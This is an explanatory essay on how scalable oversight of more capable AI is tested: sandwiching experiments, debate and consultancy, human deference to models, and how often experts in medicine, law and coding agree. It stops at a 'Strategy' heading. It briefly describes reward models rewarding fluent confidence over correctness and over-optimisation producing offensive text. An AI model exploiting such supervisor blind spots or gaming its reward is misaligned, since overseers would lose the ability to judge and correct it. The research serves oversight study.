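# Testing the supervision of superhuman AI in fields where experts agree, and what this shows about questions where they do not

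## How supervision of a stronger AI is tested against expert answers

Supervising an AI system means judging what it produces and using those judgements to correct it. People supervise today's large language models, the programs behind chatbots, by reading their answers and saying which ones are good, and developers adjust the models to match. This works as long as the people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Since about 2016, AI safety researchers have been asking what to do when the system knows more about the subject than its supervisors. They have made a small number of proposals and run fewer experiments. Most of the experiments use questions from medicine, law, programming and exam science, where experts can supply the right answers. But much of the advice people will want from very capable systems concerns forecasting, strategy, ethics and frontier science, where qualified experts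 disagree even when they look at the same evidence. It is far from clear how much successful supervision on questions about surgery or contract law shows about supervision in these fields.

### What the raters have to know

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to use human judgement in training, teaches a model to produce outputs that human raters prefer. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater judges which is better. The developer uses many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a rater would pick. The reward model then scores new answers from the original model, which is trained to produce answers that score higher.

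The raters are the only check in this loop on whether an answer is true, so their preferences have to follow quality closely. This is fairly easy for short summaries. When Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to Reddit posts in 2020, the model's summaries were better than the posters' own, although optimizing too hard against the reward model produced repetitive and offensive text. But a rater with no medical training who compares two answers about which operation suits a patient may well pick the one that reads better. The reward model then learns to score fluent, confident answers highly, and more training makes the answers more fluent and confident, whether or not the medical advice improves. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, call this a "dependency trap", in which people want help from AI where expert judgement is scarce or unreliable, but need human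 judgement to know whether the help is any good.

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems that outperform them at the task being judged. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Amodei and colleagues used the phrase in 2016 for the problem of making good use of limited human oversight. The later emphasis on systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand" comes from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022).

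In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less informed judge chooses between them. Researchers hope that false claims are easier to expose than to defend. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an assigned answer, typically a wrong one half the time, and the judge decides whether to believe it. In open consultancy, the adviser argues for the answer it prefers, which is closer to what happens when someone asks a chatbot a question. In weak-to-strong training, researchers train a stronger model on a weaker supervisor's labels, without any arguments, and measure how far it surpasses that supervisor. *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production, so the evidence for them is experimental.

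### The sandwich

If nobody knows more than an AI system, nobody can tell whether supervising it worked. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a way around this problem, called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task at which an existing model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts must then get the model to perform as well as it would under the experts' supervision.

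In one of Cotra's examples, expert software engineers give demonstrations and feedback until a model can write short functions that solve simple puzzles. People who cannot code then try to get a model to the same standard by a process of their own. In another, specialists in economics or physics train a model to write long answers to questions in their field, and people who know very little about the field try to match them. In a third, the task is translation between English and French. The experts are fluent in both languages, while the non-experts are fluent in one and have at most a dictionary for the other. Cotra expected the non-experts to need help from models that explain terms or summarise papers, or ways of splitting a problem among many people. In the strict form of the design, described by Bowman and colleagues, the non-experts may not use anything the experts have said or written.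 At the end of each round, the experts check whether the non-experts succeeded.

Cotra deliberately left out the game of Go because a program can learn to play it without human supervision. AlphaGo Zero plays better than any human, and probably makes moves that the best players could not reliably recognise as good. But a computer can determine who won from the board, and this signal alone can train the program to its full strength. Cotra wanted tasks without an automatic signal, which she called "fuzzy", such as giving advice, summarising and telling stories.

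A task can be fuzzy in Cotra's sense and still have answers on which experts agree, though later authors often reserve the word for tasks without clear criteria of success, on which reasonable experts may disagree. For example, no simple program can grade a translation for meaning and tone, but two bilingual readers may give it similar marks. In a sandwiching experiment, experts provide the standard of success that the rules of Go provide for AlphaGo Zero, but only to the extent that they agree. Cotra hoped that methods found this way would keep working on tasks that no expert can check.

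### The first test

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, ran the first experiment of this kind in 2022. One task used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, drawn largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. The other used reading-comprehension questions from QuALITY on stories of about 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that left too little time to read the whole story. A data-labelling firm recruited five participants for each task. They worked on 100 questions with a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant, which they could talk to in any way they liked, and another 100 without it.

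| Share of answers correct | MMLU | QuALITY, timed |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimate for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model scored about ten points higher on each task than people alone or the model alone, whichever did better. Some cross-examined the model by asking about each answer option as a separate true-or-false question, restarting the conversation each time so that a mistake in one answer could not carry over to the next. On QuALITY, they also asked for quotations and checked them against the story.

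The experiment departed from the strict design in several ways. No expert took part, and the researchers graded against the correct answers that came with the two datasets. In the last row, the expert figure for MMLU is what the dataset's creators assumed a committee of specialists would score, and the figure for QuALITY comes from readers without a time limit. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which no supervisor of a superhuman system could expect. The researchers also dropped one participant from each group for doing too well unaided (84% and 89%), because a person who outscores the model is no longer a non-expert. Confidence also exceeded accuracy. On MMLU, when the group's weighted vote gave an answer the highest possible confidence, 99%, that answer was right 81% of the time.

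Bowman and colleagues list the "unambiguous multiple-choice questions" among the limits of their result. Their participants found the model useful for facts but much less so for interpretation. They said that the more open a question was, such as what a story's message might be, the more the model invented things or relied on weak hints in the text. Even so, QuALITY supplied one correct option for every question.

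### When people defer

Later analysis makes the ten-point gain look less like supervision. Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and found that, on MMLU, conversations that ended in a right answer were shorter than those that ended in a wrong one (4.5 human turns against 5.6 on average), and that participants did best when they did not consult the model at all. This is consistent with participants giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's. Such a policy raises accuracy when the person and the model can each answer questions that the other can't, even if neither checks the other. The gain shrinks as the model becomes able to answer everything that the person can. The pattern is only a correlation, since people also talk longer about questions they find hard, and it did not appear in the QuALITY transcripts.

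For their experiments, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that participants were unlikely to be able to answer alone. The questions came from contract law, evidence law, medicine (mainly surgery) and Lojban, a constructed language with a formal grammar, and each offered two answers. In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online took four questions each, one from each field. They guessed, talked to GPT-3.5, and answered again. The researchers selected the questions so that the model's own guess was right on exactly three of each person's four. Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after it, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's guesses. Half of them had first read arguments by the model for both answers. This made no significant difference overall, though in an exploratory analysis these participants did better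 on the questions that the model got wrong.

In the second experiment, which gave people far more time, 106 British freelancers worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question they stated a probability, read an answer by GPT-4 that they knew to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", stated a new probability, spent about 20 minutes researching online, and gave a final probability. Half of them also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions. Participants with the list scored 73% and those without it 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. A small comparison group of ten, who had web search but no AI, also scored 73%.

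The change in participants' confidence is more troubling than their scores. After their research, participants in both groups believed the model's answer more firmly than before, including on the twelve questions where it was wrong. Many had looked for something that contradicted the model, found nothing, and taken that as evidence that it was right. One wrote of having "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". The research list contributed to this, since experts who reviewed it for those twelve questions thought only 39% of its points would lead a layperson towards the right answer.

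Both models date from 2023, the judges were laypeople and the protocols were simple. The conference version of *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) therefore limits the null result to the protocols and settings tested. Experiments on full debate have had more encouraging results. The rise in misplaced confidence is harder to attribute to the models' age, because a stronger model would be wrong less often, so people would have even more reason to trust it, including when it was wrong.

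### Where the answer key comes from

All these scores depend on an answer key, the set of answers, usually from experts, that an experiment uses to mark its participants and models. How the key is made determines which subjects an experiment can use, and *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) documents the process in unusual detail. It presents five datasets for oversight research, covering medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, with some law in the same dataset as the Lojban. Each contains worked solutions, some sound and some flawed, with the flaws marked. The datasets draw on sources where somebody had already settled the answers. The legal questions come from a guide to the bar exam and the surgical ones from a textbook for medical students. The programming problems came with test cases that a solution passes or fails, and a parser can check whether a Lojban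 sentence is grammatical.

Even so, the experts did not always agree. Of 319 difficult medical exam questions, Recchia and colleagues flagged 97 as unreliable because neither of two clinicians had arrived at the answer in the key. Such a question might be hard, the key might be wrong, or clinicians trained in Britain might differ from the American standards behind the exam. In the dataset that covers law, surgery and Lojban, reviewers judged arguments sentence by sentence, and a sentence was labelled "ambiguous" if only one of them found a fault in it. Ambiguous sentences made up 16% of those on Lojban, 17% on contract law, 20% on surgery and 23% on evidence law. One Lojban reviewer also objected that neither answer to 18 of the questions was grammatical, and the other replied that Lojban speakers disagree about the rule. Recchia and colleagues put those 18 into a separate class that other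 researchers may leave out, and they excluded the unreliable questions and the ambiguous sentences from their main evaluations.

Testing supervision against expert answers requires a reliable answer key, since a wrong key would spoil the measurement. Questions on which experts disagree are therefore excluded from the start. The conference version of *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) states that this kind of test, called sandwiching, needs "gold labels", meaning answers that the researcher can treat as correct. It also reports that almost all the models tested beat a single clinician on the medical questions. The answer key may therefore have to come from several experts who agree, rather than from one.

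Newer experiments also need answers to check against. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), non-experts guide a model in writing the requirements for a piece of software, and an expert evaluation measures how closely the document matches what they intended. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, name domains "where ground truth is contested or undefined" as a central reason to combine human and machine judgement. However, they test the idea on 1,886 items from existing benchmarks, all with known answers, and the combination scores 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. Researchers can also create the answers themselves. *Tampered ML* (2026) describes pairs of research designs that differ by one planted flaw, so the right choice is known in advance, but it concedes that some real design choices "cannot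 be adjudicated on paper".

These tests need an answer key because both the scores and the benefit of a protocol are calculated from it. A participant's score is the share of her answers that match the key, and a protocol's benefit is the score of people and model together minus the higher of their separate scores. Recchia and colleagues also needed a key to detect confirmation bias. Their participants' confidence in the model rose whether its answers were right or wrong, and only the key identifies the twelve questions on which the rise was a mistake. If lawyers or surgeons had been evenly split on the questions, the researchers could not have told from the data whether the rise in confidence was an error or learning.

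Cotra hoped that this kind of work would eventually give people trustworthy forecasts and policy advice from AI. A forecast can be checked once the event happens, perhaps years later. Much policy advice can never be checked this way, because people judge the outcome by different standards and nobody sees what the rejected policy would have done. Splitting a hard question into easier parts may not solve the problem. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that current protocols assume a person can judge each part clearly and correctly, while experts are likely to keep disagreeing about some parts. It is therefore unclear how much reason success on questions with known answers gives us to trust an oversight method on questions without them.

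## What expert consensus is and how much of it the studied fields have

An answer key records what experts agree on, so it matters how far they agree and how reliable their agreement is. Experts have a consensus on a question, and the question is settled, when qualified people working independently and from the same evidence give the same answer. A question is contested when experts still disagree after seeing the same evidence. Public controversy alone does not make a question contested. For example, many people doubt that vaccines are safe, but few immunologists do.

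Both conditions in this definition matter. If the junior members of a committee follow the chair, their unanimity is little more evidence than the chair's opinion alone. And if two doctors reach different diagnoses because only one has seen the scan, showing it to the other may end the dispute. Most studies of expert agreement record only whether the experts' first answers matched, and few have them discuss their differences afterwards. Their figures therefore count slips and misunderstandings along with lasting disagreements, and probably overstate how many questions are contested.

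### Agreement, checks and truth

An answer can have expert support, pass a check that does not depend on anyone's opinion, and be true. These are three separate properties, which is easy to forget because they occur together on a good exam question.

Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through a medium, the luminiferous aether. As *Automated alignment is harder than you think* recounts, they gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. In 1850, a physics examiner would have put the aether in the answer key because physicists agreed on it, although no test had confirmed it and it was false. Hardly any physicist then believed that light needs no medium, and nobody could show it, although it was true.

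In software, an answer can pass every test and still be wrong. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a real task in Django, a framework for building websites, which was to change how a function called escape() formats its output. One attempted fix passes all the developers' tests, because they check only what escape() returns. But the fix leaves out a matching change that a second function, urlize(), needs, so a developer who followed the code as far as urlize() would say, correctly, that the fix is wrong.

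### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a May 2026 paper from the UK AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. On a crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the correct answer. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, and experts may disagree. The paper's examples are identifying objects in images and deciding what a research paper implies.

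Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even though the rule is hard to write down. Judging whether someone has drawn the right conclusion from a body of research is much harder, especially if the studies share an assumption that may be false. The paper calls cases like this "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

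The definition of a crisp task assumes that verification and expert agreement come together. Usually they do, but the Django fix passed its tests and was still wrong. The definition of a hard-to-supervise task also involves truth, since judgement can be flawed only if there is something to get wrong. It doesn't require experts to disagree. Physicists who agreed that the aether existed judged badly, and an outsider who looked only at their agreement would have thought the question settled. Whether such errors last depends on the field. According to the paper, mistakes tend to come out in physics because hypotheses are easy to test, while correction works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test.

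### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It can mislead because some agreement happens by chance. Two raters who say "yes" to 90% of items without reading them will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If P is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance, kappa is (P − C) / (1 − C). It equals 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce.

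In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026) paired passages from French court decisions with articles of the Civil Code. Two people trained in French civil law each independently judged, for all 1,015 pairs, whether the court had applied the article without naming it.

| | Expert B: yes | Expert B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A: yes | 425 | 83 | 508 |
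| Expert A: no | 256 | 251 | 507 |
| Total | 681 | 334 | 1,015 |

The two experts gave the same verdict on 425 + 251 = 676 pairs, or 66.6%. Expert A said yes to 50% of the pairs and expert B to 67%. If they had answered at random at those rates, both would have said yes about 33.6% of the time and no about 16.4%, so they would have agreed on 50% of the pairs by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.666 − 0.500) / (1 − 0.500), or 0.33, which means the experts achieved a third of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. By the convention of Landis and Koch (1977), which *LAMUS* (2026) reproduces, this counts as "fair", while values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate", those from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect".

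Experts can agree on most answers and still have a low kappa. Floro and colleagues also gave their experts 100 control pairs, which an AI model had already judged negative. Expert A said no to all of them and expert B said no to 98, so they agreed on 98%. With so many negative answers, chance would also produce 98% agreement, which makes kappa zero. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) reports a similar result for legal analysts checking citations. Their kappa on one dataset was −0.07, while Gwet's AC1, a statistic less affected when most answers are the same, was 0.85. Kappa is safer to read together with the raw percentage of agreement.

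The same experts, doing the same task, agreed on 98% of one set of pairs and 67% of the other because the researchers picked the two sets differently. For the main set, where agreement was 67%, they kept only pairs that the AI model had judged positive, to get difficult examples. The 67% is therefore not typical of French law, or of law generally. Every agreement rate below also depends on the questions as much as on the experts.

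### Medicine

In 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of how well chatbots answer health questions. Physicians judged whether a chatbot's response met a written criterion, for example on when to refer someone for emergency care. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. The judgements cover 29,511 cases, each combining a conversation, a response and a criterion. Nearly all cases had exactly two judges, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

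The physicians agreed on more than three quarters of cases, but they said that the criterion was met 77% of the time, and two people answering at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. By a rough calculation, this puts kappa a little below 0.4, not far above the French lawyers' figure on pairs that researchers had picked for their difficulty. The physicians disagreed this much on what HealthBench calls its "consensus criteria".

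Borgohain and Mariathas looked for a part of medicine where physicians did not disagree, and largely failed to find one. Differences in how strict the physicians were accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the choice of criterion accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. Disagreement ranged from 19% for criteria about expressing uncertainty to 30% for criteria about asking for missing information. In pairwise comparisons of 26 specialties, no two differed significantly. An experimenter therefore could not remove the disagreement by excluding harsh graders or by using only one specialty, such as cardiology.

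One of their results is more encouraging. HealthBench labels some questions as uncertain because information is missing or the wording is ambiguous, and others because medicine has no firm answer. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases with missing information or ambiguous wording. Where only medical knowledge was uncertain, they disagreed on 13.4%, practically the same as the 13.2% for questions with no uncertainty. The physicians may well have agreed that a good response should admit the uncertainty. If so, experts who cannot agree on an answer can sometimes still agree on what a responsible reply looks like, and a supervisor could use that agreement. But these labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

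HealthBench asks physicians to judge text, which might be harder to agree on than a diagnosis. But the older studies that Borgohain and Mariathas cite suggest that doctors don't agree much more on diagnoses. Pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% concordance overall, but only 48% on atypia, a borderline category of abnormal cells. In field trials of the American psychiatric manual DSM-5, kappas for 23 diagnoses ranged from below 0.2 to above 0.6, with major depression at 0.28. Radiologists' disagreement rates have stayed at around 30–40%. Some of this variation comes from individual doctors being inconsistent, since pathologists who saw the same atypia biopsy a second time repeated their own diagnosis in only 53% of cases.

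HealthBench uses a language model, GPT-4.1, as its grader because there are far more responses to grade than physicians could read. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) compared the model with physicians on 3,000 examples, using a score where 1 means perfect agreement. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians, and the physicians scored 0.681 against one another. A grader is unlikely to match physicians much better than this while they differ so much among themselves.

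Firm medical agreement can also be mistaken. Doctors long blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed in the 1980s that a bacterium causes many of them. Doctors writing an answer key in the 1970s might have agreed on the cause of ulcers with a kappa close to 1 and still been wrong.

### Law

Law exams are useful for studying expert disagreement because many qualified people can mark the same script. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, reviews evidence including a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, where 1 would mean that the grades reflect only differences between the essays, not between the graders. The average of all 17 professors' grades had a reliability of 0.96.

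The figure rises from 0.58 to 0.96 because averaging cancels out individual differences, not because anybody changed their mind. A second panel of 17 similar professors would therefore produce nearly the same averages, which is useful if the aim is to grade students fairly. But a very stable answer key can also come from experts who disagree a good deal, and the averages alone would not show that disagreement.

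In a German study in Nagl's review, 15 or 16 correctors marked each of 15 scripts from a beginners' mock exam. They had the model solution but no scheme for awarding points. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest grades for the same script were 6.47 points apart on average. More recently, three reviewers independently marked German case solutions, with a single-rater reliability of 0.63. Detailed scoring guides raise agreement partly by resolving disputes and partly by specifying which considerations count, so graders can agree on the points without agreeing about the law.

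German law recognises that a legal question may have several acceptable answers. According to Nagl, an examiner may not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and the candidate has argued it consistently and with weighty reasons. A weak argument for a defensible result can still lose marks. Most oversight experiments present law as multiple-choice questions with one correct option, so they cannot apply this rule.

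Multiple-choice questions do not guarantee agreement either. In *LegalBench.PT* (2025), a set of questions on Portuguese law, pairs of participants who answered the same questions chose the same answer 62.4% of the time on average. When they agreed, their answer usually matched the answer key. The key may therefore be reliable on the questions where people agree, but at least some of the others are probably ambiguous.

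Many legal datasets don't show whether their annotators disagreed. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) notes that many studies of legal text use a single annotator or do not report agreement. It reports a kappa of 0.65 for its own question of whether a court decision is formalistic, meaning roughly that it keeps closely to the wording of the law. Other datasets resolve disagreements by vote. When the two French lawyers disagreed, a third decided, siding with the stricter of the two in 73.5% of the disputed cases. The finished dataset gives one answer for each of its 1,015 pairs, but 339 of those answers, a third of the total, rest on a two-to-one vote.

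### Programming

Programming looks like the safest of the three fields, because a computer can run the code. Much recent work on AI programming relies on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model reads a problem description and changes the code, then an automatic grader tests the result. In an actual project, a maintainer would also review the change (called a pull request, or PR) before merging it.

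METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, compared the two standards in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes by AI models without knowing who or what had written them. After adjusting for the maintainers' inconsistency, METR found that about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. On average, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the automatic grader's pass rate. Some changes did not follow the project's style or were needlessly long. Others broke unrelated code or did not solve the problem, although they had passed the tests.

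To make that adjustment, METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that their own projects had already merged. The maintainers, who were experienced, accepted only 68% of them. On average they rated these changes about 90% of the way to being acceptable, so they were mostly objecting to details. They also worked without the automatic checks that normally accompany a review.

The models in the study had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would revise the code after a first review. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may write code that maintainers like better. The study therefore provides little evidence about what AI systems can do now. It provides stronger evidence that passing tests and satisfying the responsible experts are different standards, because the same changes were judged by both.

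The tests themselves are often faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and five experienced software engineers reviewed each one. They found 249 of them broken, or 34% of the full benchmark, but did not check the other 445 tasks. A separate review, in which AI agents investigated and a researcher made the final decision, found 200 broken tasks. Some tests check for details that the instructions never mention, so they reject correct solutions. Others check too little and accept incomplete ones. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and no longer recommends the benchmark.

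Programmers agree well on narrow questions. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), two raters decided whether 150 automated checks correctly expressed a project's rules for contributors. They agreed on 94%, with a kappa of 0.72. Programmers agree less on broader questions. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026), five reviewers judged an automatic tool's findings about mismatches between a program and the documents that describe it. They were unanimous on six of the 18 findings that all five decided. Pairs of reviewers agreed 61% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.13, though the sample is very small.

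These fields do have some consensus. For example, doctors agree about most broken legs, and lawyers about most parking fines. But none of the fields is settled as a whole, and how much experts in each one agree depends heavily on which questions researchers ask.

### How disputed questions drop out

Researchers who build a test usually decide question by question what to keep, as with GPQA, which Rein and colleagues released in 2023. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it as 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by experts to be hard to answer with a search engine. Skilled non-experts got 34% right after an average of more than half an hour of web research. Even experts who had a PhD in the field or were working towards one matched the answer key on only 65% of the questions, or 74% after discounting mistakes spotted in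 retrospect.

GPQA Diamond, the version that most developers now use, has 198 questions. It includes only questions that two independent experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong, so the question's writer and both experts who checked it agree on the answer. The other 250 questions include some that were too easy for non-experts and some on which experts did not agree with the answer key. GPQA Diamond deserves its reputation for extreme difficulty among non-experts, but experts agree on its answers because the questions were selected that way.

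In the *FindTheFlaws* datasets of Recchia and colleagues, reviewers marked 2,432 of 2,653 items (92%) as reliable, but the share varied widely between datasets. The filtering removed roughly a third each of the medical exam questions and the Lojban items, but only 2% of the Python problems and none of the mathematics. It kept 382 of the 396 items based on GPQA Diamond, which is not surprising, since another team had already removed the questions that its experts got wrong.

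Each of these exclusions is sensible on its own. An invented example illustrates their combined effect. Suppose a field has 1,000 questions with two options each. An expert is right with probability 0.95 on 600 easy questions and 0.6 on the other 400, which are disputed. Three experts answer every question, their errors are independent, and the researchers keep only the questions on which all three agree.

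If each expert is right with probability p, all three are right with probability p³ and all three are wrong with probability (1 − p)³. For an easy question, these probabilities are 0.857 and 0.0001. For a disputed one, they are 0.216 and 0.064.

| | Easy | Disputed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions at the start | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Chance that three experts agree | 86% | 28% | |
| Questions kept | 514.5 | 112 | 626.5 |
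| Share of the final test | 82% | 18% | 100% |
| Wrong answers in the key | 0.1 | 25.6 | 25.7 |

The final test has about 626 questions. Disputed questions make up 18% of it, compared with 40% of the field. The answer key is wrong on about 4% of the test, almost always on disputed questions where the experts happened to make the same mistake. The key is wrong on 23% of the disputed questions in the test, and a model that gave the true answers to those would be marked wrong. The researchers can't pick out the disputed questions, because they see three experts giving the same answer, just as they do on the easy ones.

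The researchers could instead keep all 1,000 questions and use the majority answer for each. This would preserve the disputed share at 40%, but 14.5% of the key would be wrong. Requiring five experts to agree would make the key more reliable but the test less like the field it came from. Less than 1% of the key would be wrong, but only about 500 questions would remain, and just 7% of them would be disputed.

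Assuming that experts' errors are independent makes unanimity look more informative than it often is. Experts in the same field tend to read the same textbooks and train in the same institutions, so they may make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, all three experts make identical mistakes, so they agree on every question and the filter removes nothing. The key would then be wrong on 5% of the easy questions and 40% of the disputed ones, or 190 questions in all.

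## Five reasons why experts disagree

When researchers keep only the questions on which experts agree, they exclude disputes of very different kinds. Two economists who disagree about next year's inflation will find out whose forecast was closer, but two philosophers who disagree about free will are unlikely to find out who is right, and it is hard to say what could ever settle the question. A method of supervising AI might work for the economists' dispute and be useless for the philosophers', so it matters why experts disagree as well as how often.

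Experts usually disagree for one or more of five reasons. In forecasting, the outcome has not happened yet. In strategy, the outcome depends on how other people react, and nobody sees what the alternative would have led to. In frontier science, the evidence so far fits several theories. In ethics, people may agree on all the facts but weigh values differently, such as a patient's comfort and a longer life. In philosophy, there is no accepted method for resolving the question.

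The five reasons differ in whether there is a fact to be right about, whether anyone will observe it, whether experts agree on a method for finding it, and whether a track record can show which experts are better.

| | A fact to be right about? | Will anyone observe it? | An agreed method? | Does a track record identify the better experts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Yes | Yes, when the date arrives | For scoring forecasts, yes; for making them, in part | Yes, with many short-term forecasts |
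| Strategy | Usually | Only for the option people choose | In part | Rarely, unless similar situations recur |
| Frontier science | Usually | Often, but nobody knows when | Largely: find a test on which the theories differ | Slowly, with few results per person |
| Ethics | Disputed | No | No, though people may agree on who decides | No |
| Philosophy | Often disputed | No | No | No |

Ethics and philosophy look almost the same as reasons for disagreement. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) treats both as "conceptual" questions, for which we have no true answer to check against and no widely accepted method, but on which people can make progress by debating arguments. They still differ in practice, because a hospital can often resolve a conflict of values by asking the patient, and a country by holding a vote, without anybody showing who was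 right, whereas neither method could establish whether people have free will.

### When experience makes people better

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgement goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied experts whose intuition works. The two psychologists expected to disagree, but after working together for several years, they reported in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that they mostly agreed.

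Klein had studied firefighting commanders, who usually thought of only one course of action, imagined how it would play out, and went ahead if it seemed to work. Other researchers in his tradition had studied nurses who could tell that a newborn had a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, but at first could not explain how. Kahneman's early experience was the opposite. As a psychologist in the Israeli army, he had interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, but he still felt just as sure about each new candidate.

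Kahneman and Klein argue that expert intuition is reliable under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer cues that reliably predict the outcome, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Fire commanders meet both conditions, but stock traders don't meet the first, because if public information predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century physician often correctly predicted which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid, but he was spreading the disease himself by examining their tongues without washing his hands in between.

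A regular environment can still be uncertain. In poker, the better player can lose any particular hand, but good play reliably improves the odds. Kahneman and Klein put warfare in the same category.

They also found that experts are rarely good at everything in their field. Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well but signs of fraud badly. Intelligence analysts may get plenty of feedback on short-term judgements but only "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous" feedback on long-term ones, and they may carry their confidence over from one to the other. An expert's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether she is right.

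These conditions apply to intuition, meaning answers that come to mind without being worked out. A physicist who has never had feedback on a problem can still write out a derivation for others to check. The lack of quick feedback is therefore less damaging in frontier science than in long-term political forecasting, where experts rely heavily on intuition.

### Tetlock's forecasters

Philip Tetlock tested how good that feel is. He collected political and economic forecasts from the mid-1980s until 2003 and published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. According to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, he followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism, who made more than 82,000 predictions inside and outside their own fields. The Long Now Foundation gives the same number of experts but only 28,000 forecasts. The totals probably differ because of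 how forecasts were counted. Jason Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that participants rated three possible outcomes for each question, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position. Counting each outcome separately would turn 28,000 forecasts into 84,000 predictions.

Tetlock's main finding was that experts were overconfident. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he says that events to which the experts gave a 90% chance happened about 70% of the time. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. If events happen 70% of the time, a forecaster who always says 90% scores 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25 on average, while one who always says 70%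 scores 0.21. Always saying 50% also scores 0.25, so on these questions the experts' overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of knowing that the events were likely.

Accounts of Tetlock's study differ on how experts compared with other people. Kahneman and Klein write that experts did no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, concludes that experts were bad, other people were worse, and simple algorithms beat the experts. Both may be right, since some untrained people follow the news closely and others don't.

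Kahneman and Klein blame the environment rather than the experts for the failure of long-term political forecasts. They argue that if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, the twentieth century would have gone very differently, and nobody could have predicted how. They conclude that long-term political forecasting is "simply impossible". Tetlock does not go that far. From 2011, his group took part in much larger tournaments run by a research agency of the American intelligence services, and he says the results suggest that forecasting talent can be spotted and cultivated. But talent can be identified only if the questions resolve soon enough to give each forecaster a good number of scores.

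Tetlock also thinks that political experts are good at asking insightful questions, imagining possible futures and sketching options. A government might reasonably ask them what could happen and ask someone else how likely each outcome is.

### Strategy

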